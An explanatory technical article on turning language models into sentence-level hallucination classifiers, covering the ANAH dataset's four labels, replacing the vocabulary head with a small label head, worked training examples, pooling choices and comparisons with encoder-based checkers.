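# Turning a language model into a sentence-level hallucination classifier

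## The task, and how a language model produces an output

A sentence-level hallucination classifier is a language model that takes a reference document and one sentence from an answer, and returns a label for how well the document supports the sentence. Engineers usually build one from a model that writes text by replacing its last layer, which scores the possible next words, with a small layer that scores a few labels. They start from the other pretrained weights and train the whole model on sentences that people have labelled. A model that keeps its original last layer can do the same job by writing the label as text.

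Ji, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *ANAH*, compared the two on a dataset of about 12,000 sentences in English and Chinese, from about 4,300 answers to factual questions. One of their examples starts from an encyclopedia article on the polymath Omar Khayyam and asks what he contributed to mathematics. A language model answered in four sentences, here in paraphrase:

| Sentence of the answer | What the reference document has | Label | Correction |
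| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Khayyam was a mathematician and poet, best known for algebra and geometry | He solved cubic equations with conic sections | No Hallucination | none |
| He wrote a major geometry book, "Treatise on the Circumference of a Circle" | A list of surviving works, among them "On the division of a quadrant of a circle" | Contradictory Hallucination | replace the title |
| He worked on the theory of numbers and helped develop the decimal system | He contributed to the theory of irrational numbers | Unverifiable Hallucination | delete the decimal system |
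| A closing wish that the reply is helpful | nothing relevant | No Fact | none |

A sentence gets No Hallucination if it makes a factual claim that the document supports, Contradictory Hallucination if the document conflicts with the claim, and Unverifiable Hallucination if the document has no evidence for it. A sentence with no factual claim to check gets No Fact. The label on the treatise is arguable, because the article introduces its list of works with the word "include", so a further book would not strictly contradict it. A model trained on such labels also learns judgment calls like this one.

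Here, an annotator is a person or a model that assigns these labels. A generative annotator writes the evidence, the label and the correction (the last three columns) as text. A discriminative annotator returns only scores for the four labels.

### Hallucination relative to a reference

Hallucination here means content in a model's answer that a given reference document contradicts or does not support. This definition compares two texts, so a true statement can still be a hallucination. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a news article about the London mayoral race that never mentioned the year. A model's summary added "2016", which was correct but counted as a hallucination under the paper's definition because the article did not contain it. The paper distinguishes intrinsic hallucinations, which misrepresent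 material from the document, from extrinsic ones, which add material from outside it. ANAH's Contradictory and Unverifiable labels roughly correspond to these two types.

A sentence can also agree perfectly with a document that is wrong, and a checker of this kind should pass it. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical model that is given a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street and answers that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. A summarization researcher would call that answer a hallucination, but a researcher in open-domain question answering would not.

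Maynez and colleagues had human annotators read summaries of 500 BBC articles, and over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations were also factually wrong. For those systems, unsupported content was usually false. The figure probably does not apply to current models, because the pretrained summarizers in the study already had the largest share of extrinsic additions that were true, and models have learned far more since.

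There is also disagreement about how to label claims that the reference doesn't address. Liu and colleagues count an answer as hallucinated only if at least one of its claims is false according to the chosen reference, and they would mark a claim as unknown if nobody can evaluate it. ANAH counts an unsupported claim as a hallucination. An annotator trained on ANAH therefore learns, in part, to notice when a document doesn't address a claim, which is a different skill from noticing a contradiction.

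The document-relative definition is useful in practice because a classifier can have the evidence it needs in its input. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) explains that checking for hallucination requires only the evidence that the model was supposed to use, whereas checking factuality requires an external oracle.

### Why the sentence is the unit

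Benchmarks differ in how much text gets one label. *Mycelium* (2026), a meta-study of hallucination detection, sorts them into those that label whole responses, those that mark spans of text ranging from characters or words to sentences, and those that first split an answer into claims that can be checked separately.

Labeling the whole Khayyam answer "hallucinated" would be correct but nearly useless to someone who wants to repair it, because the label doesn't show where the error started. Ji and colleagues make the same criticism of earlier datasets. A token-level detector, as *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) defines the task, gives every word or word fragment a score between 0 and 1. That would isolate "decimal system", but a single word is rarely true or false. *ORION Grounded in Context* (2025) argues for proposition-sized units. It reasons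 that support is a relation between propositions, so the task should be easier for models to learn with these units, but concedes that token labels explain more.

Sentences fall between these and are easy to extract automatically, but one sentence may contain several claims. The Khayyam sentence about numbers gets a single label, even though the article roughly supports one half of it and not the other.

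Sentence labels also let us track errors through an answer. In ANAH's English data, 58.5% of sentences were hallucinated when an earlier sentence in the same answer had been, compared with 14.6% when none had. Ji and colleagues interpret this as hallucinations accumulating, but some of the gap must come from the dataset mixing two kinds of answers. GPT-3.5 wrote some with access to the document, and about 9% of the English sentences in those were hallucinated. A weaker model wrote the others without the document, and the share there was about 57%. An early error is therefore a strong sign that the weaker model wrote the answer, whether or not that error causes later ones.

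### From tokens to an output

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list called the vocabulary. *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training* (Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2018) describes the first GPT model, which is small enough to use as an example. Its vocabulary has roughly 40,000 tokens.

The model first turns each token into a vector of 768 numbers and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. Twelve layers then update these vectors in sequence. Within a layer, attention mixes information from other positions into each vector, and a small feed-forward network then transforms each vector separately. The hidden state at a position is the vector that the top layer outputs there.

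In a GPT-style model, each token can attend only to itself and the tokens before it, so the hidden state at the tenth token can depend only on tokens one to ten. This restriction is needed because the model learns to predict every next token from the ones before it. If a position could draw on later tokens, its input would include the token it has to predict. Only the hidden state at the last token can reflect the whole text, so that is the natural place for a classifier to read off a label.

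The output head comes last. It is a matrix W with one row for each token in the vocabulary. Multiplying it by the hidden state h gives one score per token, and the softmax function turns the scores z into probabilities:

z = W h,  p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

If three tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0, the softmax gives them probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The backbone is all the pretrained layers below the head.

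A forward pass is one run of a text through all the model's layers. To write, the model makes a forward pass, picks a token using the resulting probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process. An annotation of sixty tokens takes sixty passes in sequence, although the later ones take less computation because software stores and reuses earlier results. A label needs only one pass over the input.

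### Fine-tuning, and how to score an annotator

Pretraining fits all these weights to a large body of plain text, which for the first GPT was over 7,000 unpublished books. Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller set of examples for one task. Suppose the model gives the treatise sentence a probability of 0.2 for Contradictory, the label people chose. The loss is −ln 0.2, about 1.6. Training shifts the weights slightly to raise this probability, which lowers the loss, then moves on to the next example.

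Precision, recall and F1 measure how well an annotator finds hallucinated sentences. Suppose four of ten sentences are hallucinated, and the annotator flags five, three of them correctly. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, 3/5 or 0.60. Recall is the share of hallucinated sentences that the annotator flags, 3/4 or 0.75. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / (0.60 + 0.75), or 0.67. With four labels, each label has its own F1 score, and the four scores are averaged. The "weighted" average weights each label by its number of sentences, while the "macro" average counts all labels equally. In a simpler case with two labels, if a model scores 0.9 on a label with 90 sentences and 0.1 on a label with 10, the weighted average is 0.82 and the macro average is 0.50.

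Those measures require a yes-or-no decision on every sentence, but AUROC is calculated from raw scores. It is the chance that a randomly chosen hallucinated item scores higher than a randomly chosen supported one. If two hallucinated sentences score 0.9 and 0.4 and two supported ones score 0.6 and 0.1, the hallucinated sentence scores higher in three of the four pairs, so AUROC is 0.75. Random scoring gives an AUROC of about 0.5. *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones* (2025), for example, uses AUROC to measure how well signals such as a token's probability separate hallucinated tokens from the rest.

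### Where classifier heads come from

Researchers have put new heads on language models since the first GPT. Radford and colleagues pretrained that model to predict text, then fed the top-layer vector at the last token into an added linear layer with one output per label, followed by a softmax. One of their tasks was textual entailment, where the input was a premise, a separator and a hypothesis, and the labels were entailment, contradiction and neutral. ANAH's task is nearly the same if the reference document is the premise and the answer sentence is the hypothesis.

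Later the same year, *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) let attention run in both directions instead of only backwards. Its classifier uses the hidden state at a special token at the start of the input. For K labels and hidden states of H numbers, this adds only a K × H matrix of weights. The smaller BERT, built to match GPT in size, averaged 79.6 on a set of language-understanding tasks where GPT averaged 75.1. Devlin and colleagues credit the two-way attention, although BERT also had English Wikipedia in its pretraining data. Models of this kind became the standard text classifiers, but they are poorly suited to writing text from left to right.

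Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, built FactCC, a BERT classifier that takes a news article and one summary sentence and returns "consistent" or "inconsistent". Labelling enough examples by hand was too expensive, so they made about a million training examples by taking sentences from articles and either paraphrasing them or corrupting them by swapping names, numbers or pronouns, or by adding negations. On 503 real summary sentences that they labelled themselves, FactCC reached 74.2% accuracy with both classes counted equally. The same BERT model trained on existing entailment or fact-checking data got about 52%, close to chance, so the improvement came from the training examples.

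FactCC's F1 on that test was only 0.51, which shows why one metric is not enough. Suppose 20 of 200 sentences are hallucinated, and an annotator labels 75% of each class correctly. Its class-balanced accuracy is 75%, but it flags 15 hallucinated sentences and 45 that are not hallucinated, so its precision is 0.25 and its F1 is 0.375.

Kryściński and colleagues also trained a version with extra heads that highlight the relevant passage in the article and the suspect words in the summary. Its accuracy was about 1.3 points lower, but people who checked summaries with the highlights worked 21% faster. This is an early, small example of the trade-off between giving only a verdict and giving the evidence with it.

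The method also descends from reward models, which score text so that the scores can be used to train another model or rank its answers. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues initialized a reward model as a random linear function of a language model's final hidden state, citing the GPT paper, and trained it on people's choices among four candidate texts. The language model was a GPT-2 model with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and hidden states of 1,280 numbers, so a single row of 1,280 weights replaced a vocabulary head of about 64 million. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, describes the same change as removing the "final unembedding layer". According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the most common implementation of a reward model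 puts a small linear head on the hidden state at the last non-padding token, as standard software for sequence classification does.

A single score can be sensitive to small factual changes. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), the larger reward model 97.2% of the time preferred an original summary to a copy that reversed the participants' roles. But the model also tended to prefer longer summaries, and readers can't tell from a score which tendency produced it. *R1-Reward* (2025) makes the same objection to scalar rewards in general, and adds that training on them discards the explanations human annotators can supply.

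Ji and colleagues adapted the reward-model design to classify hallucinations, with four outputs instead of one, partly so that the scores could later be used to train other models. They also trained a generative annotator from the same family of models, which writes an annotation instead of returning a label. It was more accurate than the classifier but much slower.

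## Replacing the output head, step by step

Ji and colleagues describe the change of output layer in a single sentence. The other details have to come mainly from the public code for InternLM2, the open model family they started from, and from papers that build the same kind of classifier for other tasks.

### From the input to four scores

The model's input joins the question, the reference document and the sentence into one text. In ANAH's prompts for written annotation, the sentence comes after the document. This order matters because tokens attend only backwards, so the vectors at the sentence's tokens can draw on the document only if it comes first. Otherwise, only later positions could combine the two.

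The "document" in this input is usually an excerpt. For the written annotations, Ji and colleagues used keyword search and text-similarity models to pick a window of the article for each sentence, about 400 tokens long in English and 540 in Chinese. When this search found no evidence, they tried again with a window six times as long. If the window misses the relevant passage, a supported sentence looks unverifiable whichever output head the model uses.

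The text then goes through the backbone. InternLM2-7B looks up a vector of 4,096 numbers for each token, updates the vectors in 32 layers, and rescales each one in a final normalization step, leaving one hidden state per token. The classifier normally uses the last token's hidden state. *Leveraging Conditional Mutual Information to Improve Large Language Model Fine-Tuning For Classification* (2025) describes this choice as typical for models without a special classification token.

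The final position in a row may not hold the input's last token, because software processes inputs in batches and fills up the shorter ones with padding tokens. The InternLM2 code on Hugging Face, a site where developers publish models, computes label scores at every position, then keeps only the scores from the position just before each input's first padding token.

InternLM2 uses the same token ID for padding and for the end of a text. If an engineer appends an end-of-text token to each input, the search for padding stops at that token, and the code reads the state just before it. This may not be the state the engineer intended to read, but it does no harm if it happens in both training and use.

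The new head computes z = W h from the chosen hidden state h and applies the softmax, like the vocabulary head, but W has one row per label instead of one per token. With four labels and hidden states of d numbers, W is 4 × d. *Fine-Tuning Causal LLMs for Text Classification* (Yousefiramandi and Cooney, 2026) writes the scores as W h + b, where b holds a fixed number for each label that is added to its score on every input. The InternLM2 code leaves b out.

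A head can also have more than one layer. In experiments for *BaseReward* (2025), a reward model that takes images as well as text, a single linear layer performed worst, and two layers with a nonlinear function performed best. Ji and colleagues used one linear layer and did not report trying a deeper head, so it's unclear whether one would have been more accurate.

### A worked example, through to the loss

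Human annotators labelled the sentence that credits Omar Khayyam with a "Treatise on the Circumference of a Circle" as a Contradictory Hallucination. This example uses that sentence, with invented numbers and hidden states that have only three entries. The backbone produces h = (2, 1, −1) at the last token.

| Label | Row of W | Score z | exp(z) | Probability p | Target y | p − y |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
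| No Hallucination | (1, 0.5, 0.5) | 2.0 | 7.39 | 0.61 | 0 | 0.61 |
| Contradictory | (0.5, −0.5, −0.5) | 1.0 | 2.72 | 0.22 | 1 | −0.78 |
| Unverifiable | (0, 1, 0.5) | 0.5 | 1.65 | 0.14 | 0 | 0.14 |
| No Fact | (−0.5, 0, 0) | −1.0 | 0.37 | 0.03 | 0 | 0.03 |

The score for Contradictory, for example, is 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.0. The exponentials of the four scores sum to 12.12, and dividing each by this sum gives the probabilities. The classifier would wrongly pick No Hallucination. If we only need to know whether the sentence is hallucinated, we can add the probabilities for the two hallucination labels, which gives 0.36.

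The loss is the cross-entropy, −ln p for the correct label, which here is −ln 0.224, or about 1.50. The last column of the table shows how the loss reacts to each score: a positive number means that lowering the score would reduce the loss. Each row of W therefore changes by

w_k ← w_k − η (p_k − y_k) h

where η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. The row for Contradictory moves towards h and the other three move away from it, with the largest push on the row that was most confidently wrong.

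With η = 0.1, far larger than anyone would use on a real model, one step raises the probability of Contradictory from 0.22 to 0.38 and lowers the loss to 0.96. No Hallucination still has the highest probability, 0.45, so the classifier would need another step or two to label this sentence correctly.

That calculation changes only W. Full training also passes the error back through h into the backbone, adjusting its weights so that similar inputs produce hidden states that W can separate more easily. The backbone has most of the learning capacity because it is much larger than W.

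### How much of the model is new

The configuration file for InternLM2-7B on Hugging Face gives a vocabulary of 92,544 tokens and hidden states of 4,096 numbers. The two heads therefore compare as follows:

vocabulary head: 92,544 × 4,096 = 379,060,224 weights
label head: 4 × 4,096 = 16,384 weights

At the two bytes per weight specified in the file, the original output head takes up about 758 megabytes and the four-label head about 33 kilobytes. *HARVE* (2026), a study of reward models, lists a hidden size of 6,144 for the 20B model, so a four-label head for that model has 24,576 weights.

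The head can be even smaller, with only a single row of weights. For multiple-choice questions, *Punching Above Their Weight* (2026) puts each candidate answer into its own input and scores them all with the same row, which has 1,024 weights in a Qwen3 model of 0.6 billion parameters. This design would need four passes per sentence to score ANAH's four labels.

The other dimensions in the configuration file imply about 7.36 billion weights in the InternLM2-7B backbone. These include the input table that turns tokens into vectors, all 32 layers and the final normalization. They all start training at their pretrained values, so only about two weights in a million are new.

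Removing the vocabulary head doesn't affect the input table, because InternLM2 stores the two as separate matrices. *Noisy Channel Language Model Prompting for Few-Shot Text Classification* (2021), by contrast, describes a model that uses a single matrix for both during pretraining. Such a model still needs that matrix for its input, so replacing the head saves no weights.

The InternLM2 code fills a new head with random numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.02. If the entries of h have a typical size of about 1, each starting score is a sum of 4,096 small random terms, with a spread of about 0.02 × √4,096 = 1.28. The untrained head therefore gives some labels arbitrarily higher scores than others. Giving every label a probability of 0.25 would produce a loss of ln 4, about 1.39, per sentence, and a random head's average loss is somewhat higher.

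Random initialization is standard for this kind of head. The *InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024) describes a reward model from the same family, with a randomly initialized output layer that returns one score. Its developers append a special token to every input and always read the score at that token.

### ANAH's training recipe

Ji and colleagues give short lists of settings for both of their annotators:

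| Setting | Discriminative annotator | Generative annotator |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting model | InternLM2-7B and 20B | InternLM2-7B |
| Epochs (passes through the training data) | 2 | 1 |
| Batch size | 8 | 2 |
| Learning rate | 0.00001 | 0.00004 |
| Maximum input length | 16k tokens | 16k tokens |
| Optimizer | AdamW, linear schedule | AdamW, linear schedule |
| Hardware | 8 Nvidia A800 GPUs | 8 Nvidia A800 GPUs |

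They also trained a 20B generative annotator, but the listed settings cover only the 7B model, which took about an hour to train. They give no training time for the classifier.

The training run is short. ANAH has 12,188 annotated sentences, and the published tables of right and wrong labels cover about 1,560 of them. If those are the whole test set, about 10,600 remain for training. With a batch size of 8, two epochs take about 2,650 updates. The paper doesn't specify whether that batch size is per GPU. If it is, the total batch size is 64 and two epochs take about 330 updates.

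The new head can learn quickly even at a learning rate of 0.00001, although its random starting weights are much larger, at about 0.02. AdamW, a standard variant of gradient descent, moves each weight by roughly the learning rate at every update, so a weight can shift by 0.001 in a hundred updates. If all 4,096 weights in a row shift by that much in a helpful direction, the score for that label changes by about 3.

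Anyone reproducing the classifier has to guess several details. Ji and colleagues do not say at which token they read the hidden state, how they arranged the question, document and sentence in the input, or whether the head has a bias. They don't name the loss or mention weighting it by label. Their wording suggests that they trained all the weights, though it doesn't rule out LoRA, which freezes the pretrained weights and trains small added matrices.

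The code doesn't show how Ji and colleagues trained the classifier either. Their public repository lists annotators that write annotations, but no discriminative model and no script for training one. They probably used cross-entropy on the state at the end of the sentence, the default in standard software, but this is a guess.

### One pass per sentence, or one per answer

The model can process one sentence per pass, together with the question and the document, and the classifier then reads the state at the end of the input. Alternatively, the model can process the whole answer in a single pass, and the classifier reads the state at the end of each sentence.

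Ji and colleagues call their classifier "process-supervised", a term from work on reward models that score each step of a solution. The term hints that the classifier runs once per answer, because such models can score all the steps together. But they describe the generative annotator's training data as having one sample per sentence. The details they report fit either one pass per answer or one pass per sentence.

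The layouts differ in which text the hidden state can depend on. With one pass per sentence, it depends on the question, the document and the current sentence. The treatise sentence begins with "He", so the model has to infer from the question who "He" is, which is easy because the question names Khayyam. It would be much harder to interpret a sentence like "It took him two more years", whose meaning depends on the previous sentence. An engineer can fix this by including the earlier sentences in the input and still having the model output only one label.

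With one pass per answer, the state at the end of the treatise sentence also draws on the opening sentence, but later sentences, such as the remark about the decimal system, can't affect it or its scores. The document has to come before the answer in this layout, because otherwise the states at the sentence ends would contain no evidence from it. With one pass per sentence, the order matters less, because the final token can attend to everything.

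Access to earlier sentences could also let the classifier learn a shortcut. ANAH mixes answers from two models, and the weaker one hallucinated far more often, so the classifier could learn to recognize that model's answers and rate their sentences as likely hallucinations without checking them. This would raise its score on ANAH's test set, which mixes the same two kinds of answers, but would fail on answers from other models. Using one pass per sentence gives the classifier less text from which to recognize the model, though the style of a single sentence can still be enough.

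*Improving Transfer Learning for Sequence Labeling Tasks* (2025) argues that backward-only attention often hurts when every token needs a label, because the right label may depend on the words that follow. The thesis proposes lifting this restriction in some groups of layers during both fine-tuning and inference. The problem is milder when the label is predicted at the end of a sentence, because the whole sentence is already available. However, an occasional sentence only makes sense in light of the next one.

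Running one pass per answer instead of one per sentence greatly reduces the number of tokens processed when all the sentences share one short document. Suppose the question has 30 tokens, the document window 400, and each of four sentences 20. Four separate passes process 4 × 450 = 1,800 tokens, while a single pass over the whole answer processes 510. However, ANAH's pipeline picks a separate window for each sentence. If the four windows don't overlap, a single pass has to include all of them and processes 1,710 tokens, only 90 fewer than four separate passes.

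Replacing the output head takes little new code. The InternLM2 classifier already computes scores at every position and discards all but one set. To train on all of an answer's sentence labels in one pass, an engineer keeps the scores at the end of each sentence and averages their losses.

### Last token, average or something else

The last token isn't the only option. "Pooling" is the general name for turning the hidden states of all the tokens into one vector, and Yousefiramandi and Cooney compared four ways of doing it. They fine-tuned a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, using LoRA, to sort patents by subject. One dataset has five classes with one correct answer per patent, and the other has 14 categories of which several can apply. The figures are F1 scores, averaged over up to four training runs with different random seeds:

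| Vector given to the head | Five classes | 14 categories |
| --- | --- | --- |
| State at the last token | 0.853 | 0.866 |
| Mean of all states | 0.864 | 0.851 |
| Largest value in each dimension | 0.834 | 0.840 |
| State at a learned token | 0.301 | 0.000 |

The last token and the mean perform almost equally well. The differences of 0.011 and 0.015 are small compared with the variation between experiments in the same paper, where the same model with the same LoRA size scores 0.785 on the 14 categories in the main comparison and 0.866 in this one. Some training runs of this setup also failed completely, and the main results leave them out.

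The learned token failed badly. Yousefiramandi and Cooney suggest that a new token can't gather enough information when the pretrained weights are frozen and training is short, but the token's position is a simpler explanation. They put it at the start of the input, where BERT has its classification token. In a model with backward-only attention, a token at the start can attend only to itself, so its hidden state is the same for every patent. A head that always receives the same vector must always give the same answer, and scores of 0.301 and 0.000 are about what that would produce. The result is therefore evidence against putting the token at the start, but provides little evidence about learned tokens in general. A learned token at the end can attend to the whole input, and the InternLM2 reward model computes its score from a token in that position.

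The near-tie between the last token and the mean probably doesn't carry over to hallucination checking. A patent's subject shows up throughout its text, so averaging loses little. But a hallucination checker's input might have 400 tokens of document and 20 of the sentence, and an average would give the sentence less than 5% of the weight. The document's tokens also come first, so their hidden states contain no information about the sentence. Averaging over only the sentence's tokens would avoid both problems, but Yousefiramandi and Cooney had no reason to test that.

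### Choosing among four label tokens is the same classifier

A language model can also classify with its original head. Suppose the prompt lists the four labels as A, B, C and D and asks for one letter. The vocabulary head has a row o_v for every token v, and the probability of the letter k is

p(k) = exp(o_k · h) / Σ_v exp(o_v · h)

where the sum runs over all 92,544 tokens. Now ignore everything except the four letters and rescale their probabilities to sum to 1. The sum over the vocabulary cancels, which leaves

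p(k | A to D) = exp(o_k · h) / (exp(o_A · h) + exp(o_B · h) + exp(o_C · h) + exp(o_D · h))

The probabilities of the four letters are the softmax of W h, where h is the hidden state and W consists of the vocabulary head's rows for those letters. W has the same size, 4 × 4,096, and the same form as the new head. So a model that picks one of four label tokens is already a linear classifier on the hidden state, with rows taken from the vocabulary head instead of initialized randomly.

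Training can also treat the two identically. *SALSA* (Berdichevsky, Nahum-Gefen and Ben Zaken, 2025) uses a prompt that assigns a token to each class and ends with an answer template that has a gap for the label. One forward pass gives the scores at the gap. The method keeps only the scores of the class tokens, applies the softmax, and trains with cross-entropy, exactly as in the worked example.

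Ordinary fine-tuning on written labels differs slightly, because the loss covers the whole vocabulary. That loss splits into two parts:

−ln p(k) = −ln p(k | A to D) − ln p(A to D)

The first term is the classifier's loss. The second is a penalty for putting probability on tokens that aren't labels. If the label letters together get half of the probability, the penalty is ln 2, so the loss in the worked example would be 1.50 + 0.69 = 2.19. Once the model reliably answers with a letter, the penalty is close to zero and both methods minimize almost the same loss.

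The starting values of W remain a real difference. Pretrained rows can help because a model that has learned to follow instructions often produces a sensible letter before any fine-tuning. Berdichevsky and colleagues measured how much the choice of label tokens matters on RTE, a small textual entailment dataset with about 2,400 training pairs.

Before fine-tuning, the model was right 85.5% of the time with "Y" for entailment and "N" for its absence. Swapping the two letters reduced accuracy to 44.7%, even though the prompt explained the swap. After fine-tuning, accuracy was 95.4% with the original labels and 94.0% with the swapped ones. Digits and the letters A and B gave 89% to 91% before fine-tuning and 94% to 95% after it. Fine-tuning on a few thousand examples removed almost all of the disadvantage of the swapped labels, and ANAH has several times as many examples.

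Berdichevsky and colleagues also tested a randomly initialized linear head on the last token. On RTE, it learned more slowly than the pretrained rows for the label tokens, and its accuracy stayed lower throughout the plotted training. This is some evidence for starting from the pretrained rows, but they used the same training settings for both, without tuning either, and a new head might do better with its own learning rate.

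*Speech-Based Cognitive Screening* (Taherinezhad, Momeni Nezhad et al., 2025) fine-tuned several models to detect cognitive impairment from transcripts of people describing a picture. Training the model to produce a label word usually worked best, but it failed almost completely for MedAlpaca 7B, a model trained on medical text. Adding a classification head raised that model's F1 from 0.06 to 0.82. The test set had only 71 people, so small differences between models mean little, but this difference is far too large to be chance. A team that gets poor results with label words has good reason to try a classification head before giving up on the model.

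Label tokens can also let a model handle a new set of labels without retraining, whereas a head with four fixed rows would need new training data for a fifth label. *Koa-decision* (Dai, Pentyala and colleagues, 2026) does this by adding new tokens to the vocabulary for use as labels and shuffling which token stands for which class from one training example to the next. No row of W can then come to mean "contradictory", so the model has to use the class descriptions in the prompt to choose the right token.

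The remaining difference is that ANAH's generative annotator writes other text before the label. In the examples that Ji and colleagues publish, it first copies the relevant passage from the document, then writes the label, then the correction. It still uses a hidden state to choose among label tokens, but that state can draw on the copied passage as well as the original input. For the treatise sentence, the list of Khayyam's surviving works would be only a few tokens away. A discriminative annotator has to find that passage and compare it with the sentence in a single pass through its layers.

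The annotator writes the correction after the label, so with backward-only attention the correction can't influence the label. Training on corrections might still improve the model's weights, but when the annotator is in use, only the evidence can help it choose the label.

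## What the reused weights contribute

Pretraining can help a hallucination classifier in two ways. It gives the backbone reading comprehension, including the ability to recognize when two differently worded passages make the same claim. It also stores facts about the world in the weights, so even without a source document, the classifier may flag as false the claim that Omar Khayyam developed the decimal system.

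ANAH's task mainly needs the reading skill, because its labels describe what the document supports and not what is true.

### Taking the reference document away

Ji and colleagues tested how far stored knowledge goes by withholding the document, so that the annotators had to label each sentence from memory. Half of the test set covers topics that never appeared in training, and the other half has new questions about familiar topics. The figures are accuracies in percent:

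| Annotator | New topics, with document | New topics, without | Familiar topics, with document | Familiar topics, without |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Discriminative, 7B | 69.15 | 60.15 | 70.86 | 61.32 |
| Discriminative, 20B | 72.10 | 63.75 | 75.95 | 64.37 |
| Generative, 7B | 77.89 | 57.34 | 78.12 | 58.69 |
| Generative, 20B | 80.21 | 59.51 | 81.81 | 61.20 |

Without the document, the discriminative annotators lost 8 to 12 points and the generative ones lost 19 to 21, so the generative annotators went from ahead to behind. On new topics, the 7B generative annotator led its discriminative counterpart by 8.7 points with the document and trailed it by 2.8 points without it.

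An accuracy of 60% is only slightly better than always answering No Hallucination, which would score about 57% because that share of the test sentences has that label. Working from memory, without the document, the 7B generative annotator did about as well as this constant answer, and the 20B classifier did about 7 points better. The weighted F1 scores show somewhat more skill. The constant answer would get about 41, while these annotators got between 53 and 62, so they did identify some of the hallucinated sentences.

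Some of this skill may not depend on stored facts. For example, a closing sentence such as "I hope this helps" is recognizable as No Fact without any document. The style of a sentence may also reveal which model wrote it, but knowing the model would add little to accuracy by itself. No Hallucination is the most common label even in the weaker model's English answers, at 41%, so it would remain the best guess.

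However, the test makes it hard for stored knowledge to help. Ji and colleagues took their documents from Wikipedia, Baidu Baike and Encyclopedia Britannica because developers often pretrain on these sources, so the backbone had probably seen many of the articles. But to label a claim Unverifiable, a model working from memory would have to know what an article leaves out, which is much harder than knowing what it contains.

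It is unclear why the generative annotator lost more, but one possible reason is that it was trained to copy a passage from the document before writing a label. Without a document, it has to skip this step or invent a passage, and an invented passage could lead it to the wrong label. The classifier doesn't have this step. Ji and colleagues don't say whether they retrained the annotators for this test. If they didn't, the generative annotator was also following a procedure that didn't fit its input.

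A less flattering explanation is that the classifier never used the document as well as the generative annotator did, so it had a smaller advantage to lose. With the document, the 7B classifier scored only about 12 points above the constant answer on new topics, compared with 21 for the generative annotator.

The origin of the answers may matter too. An early InternLM-7B generated the low-quality half, and both annotators start from InternLM2. If the newer models learned some of the same false claims, the older model's mistakes would match their training, and an annotator that writes out its evidence might repeat them.

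Nobody has tested any of these explanations. Retraining both annotators without documents would be a good first test, because the gap should shrink if the missing copying step causes it. Neither annotator is accurate enough to use without a document.

### What a larger backbone adds

Increasing the model size from 7B to 20B raised the classifier's accuracy by 3.0 points on new topics and 5.1 on familiar ones. The generative annotator gained 2.3 and 3.7 points. Each half of the test set has about 780 sentences, so an accuracy near 70% has a standard error of about 1.6 points, and the smaller gains could be partly due to chance. But the larger model also did better in all four comparisons without the document, so the larger size probably does improve accuracy.

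On new topics, the larger classifier gained 3.6 points without the document and 3.0 with it. These gains are modest for nearly three times as many weights, given that switching the 7B model from classification to written annotation gained 8.7 points on the same topics. The similar gains with and without the document would fit a larger store of facts better than a large improvement in reading, though the differences are too small to settle it.

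Size can matter much more among smaller models. Abbes, Prato and colleagues (2025), in *Small Encoders Can Rival Large Decoders in Detecting Groundedness*, fine-tuned Llama models to decide whether a passage contains the answer to a question. This task is related to hallucination detection, but there is no answer to check yet. On SQuAD 2.0, which includes unanswerable questions, accuracy was 56.8% with 1 billion weights, 82.2% with 3 billion and 91.1% with 8 billion. On NewsQA, which has questions about news stories, accuracy was 84.0%, 86.4% and 92.3% for the same sizes. The smallest model's NewsQA result suggests it could learn this kind of task, so its poor result on SQuAD 2.0 may have more to do with the training than with its size.

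### Small encoders trained for the same job

The obvious alternative to a converted language model is an encoder like BERT, which attends in both directions and usually has a few hundred million weights. In *LettuceDetect*, Kovács and Recski (2025) trained one on RAGTruth, a dataset of 18,000 answers and summaries that language models wrote from supplied material. People marked the passages that the material didn't support.

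Their backbone was ModernBERT, an encoder that accepts up to 8,192 tokens, where the original BERT stopped at 512. The input joins the source material, the question and the answer, and a small head labels every answer token as supported or hallucinated. The scores below are F1 for the simpler question of whether an answer contains any hallucination:

| Checker | Weights | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
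| GPT-4 Turbo, with a prompt only | not public | 63.4 |
| Luna, an earlier encoder | not given | 65.4 |
| LettuceDetect base | 150 million | 76.1 |
| Llama 2, fine-tuned | 13 billion | 78.7 |
| LettuceDetect large | 396 million | 79.2 |
| RAG-HAT, a fine-tuned Llama 3 | 8 billion | 83.9 |

The large ModernBERT version matched a fine-tuned Llama 2 model 33 times its size, and located hallucinated passages better, with an F1 of 58.9 against 52.7. But the comparison is uneven because Llama 2 is older than ModernBERT. RAG-HAT, which used the newer Llama 3, scored 4.7 points higher than the ModernBERT version. Its training was also more elaborate, and taught the model to describe each hallucination as well as label it.

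Kovács and Recski report processing 30 to 60 examples per second on one GPU. They don't name the GPU or time the Llama models on it, so it's unclear how much faster their model is.

Training data can matter more than model size. *MiniCheck* (2024) describes a checker built on Flan-T5, a 770-million-weight model that reads its input in both directions before writing. The paper tests the checker on ten datasets in which people judged whether a document supports a claim. With both classes counted equally, its accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 75.3% for GPT-4, the best of the eight large models in the study. Running the 13,000 test examples cost $107 with GPT-4 and $0.24 with the checker. Current frontier models are much stronger than that GPT-4, so this near-tie is weak evidence of how the checker compares with them.

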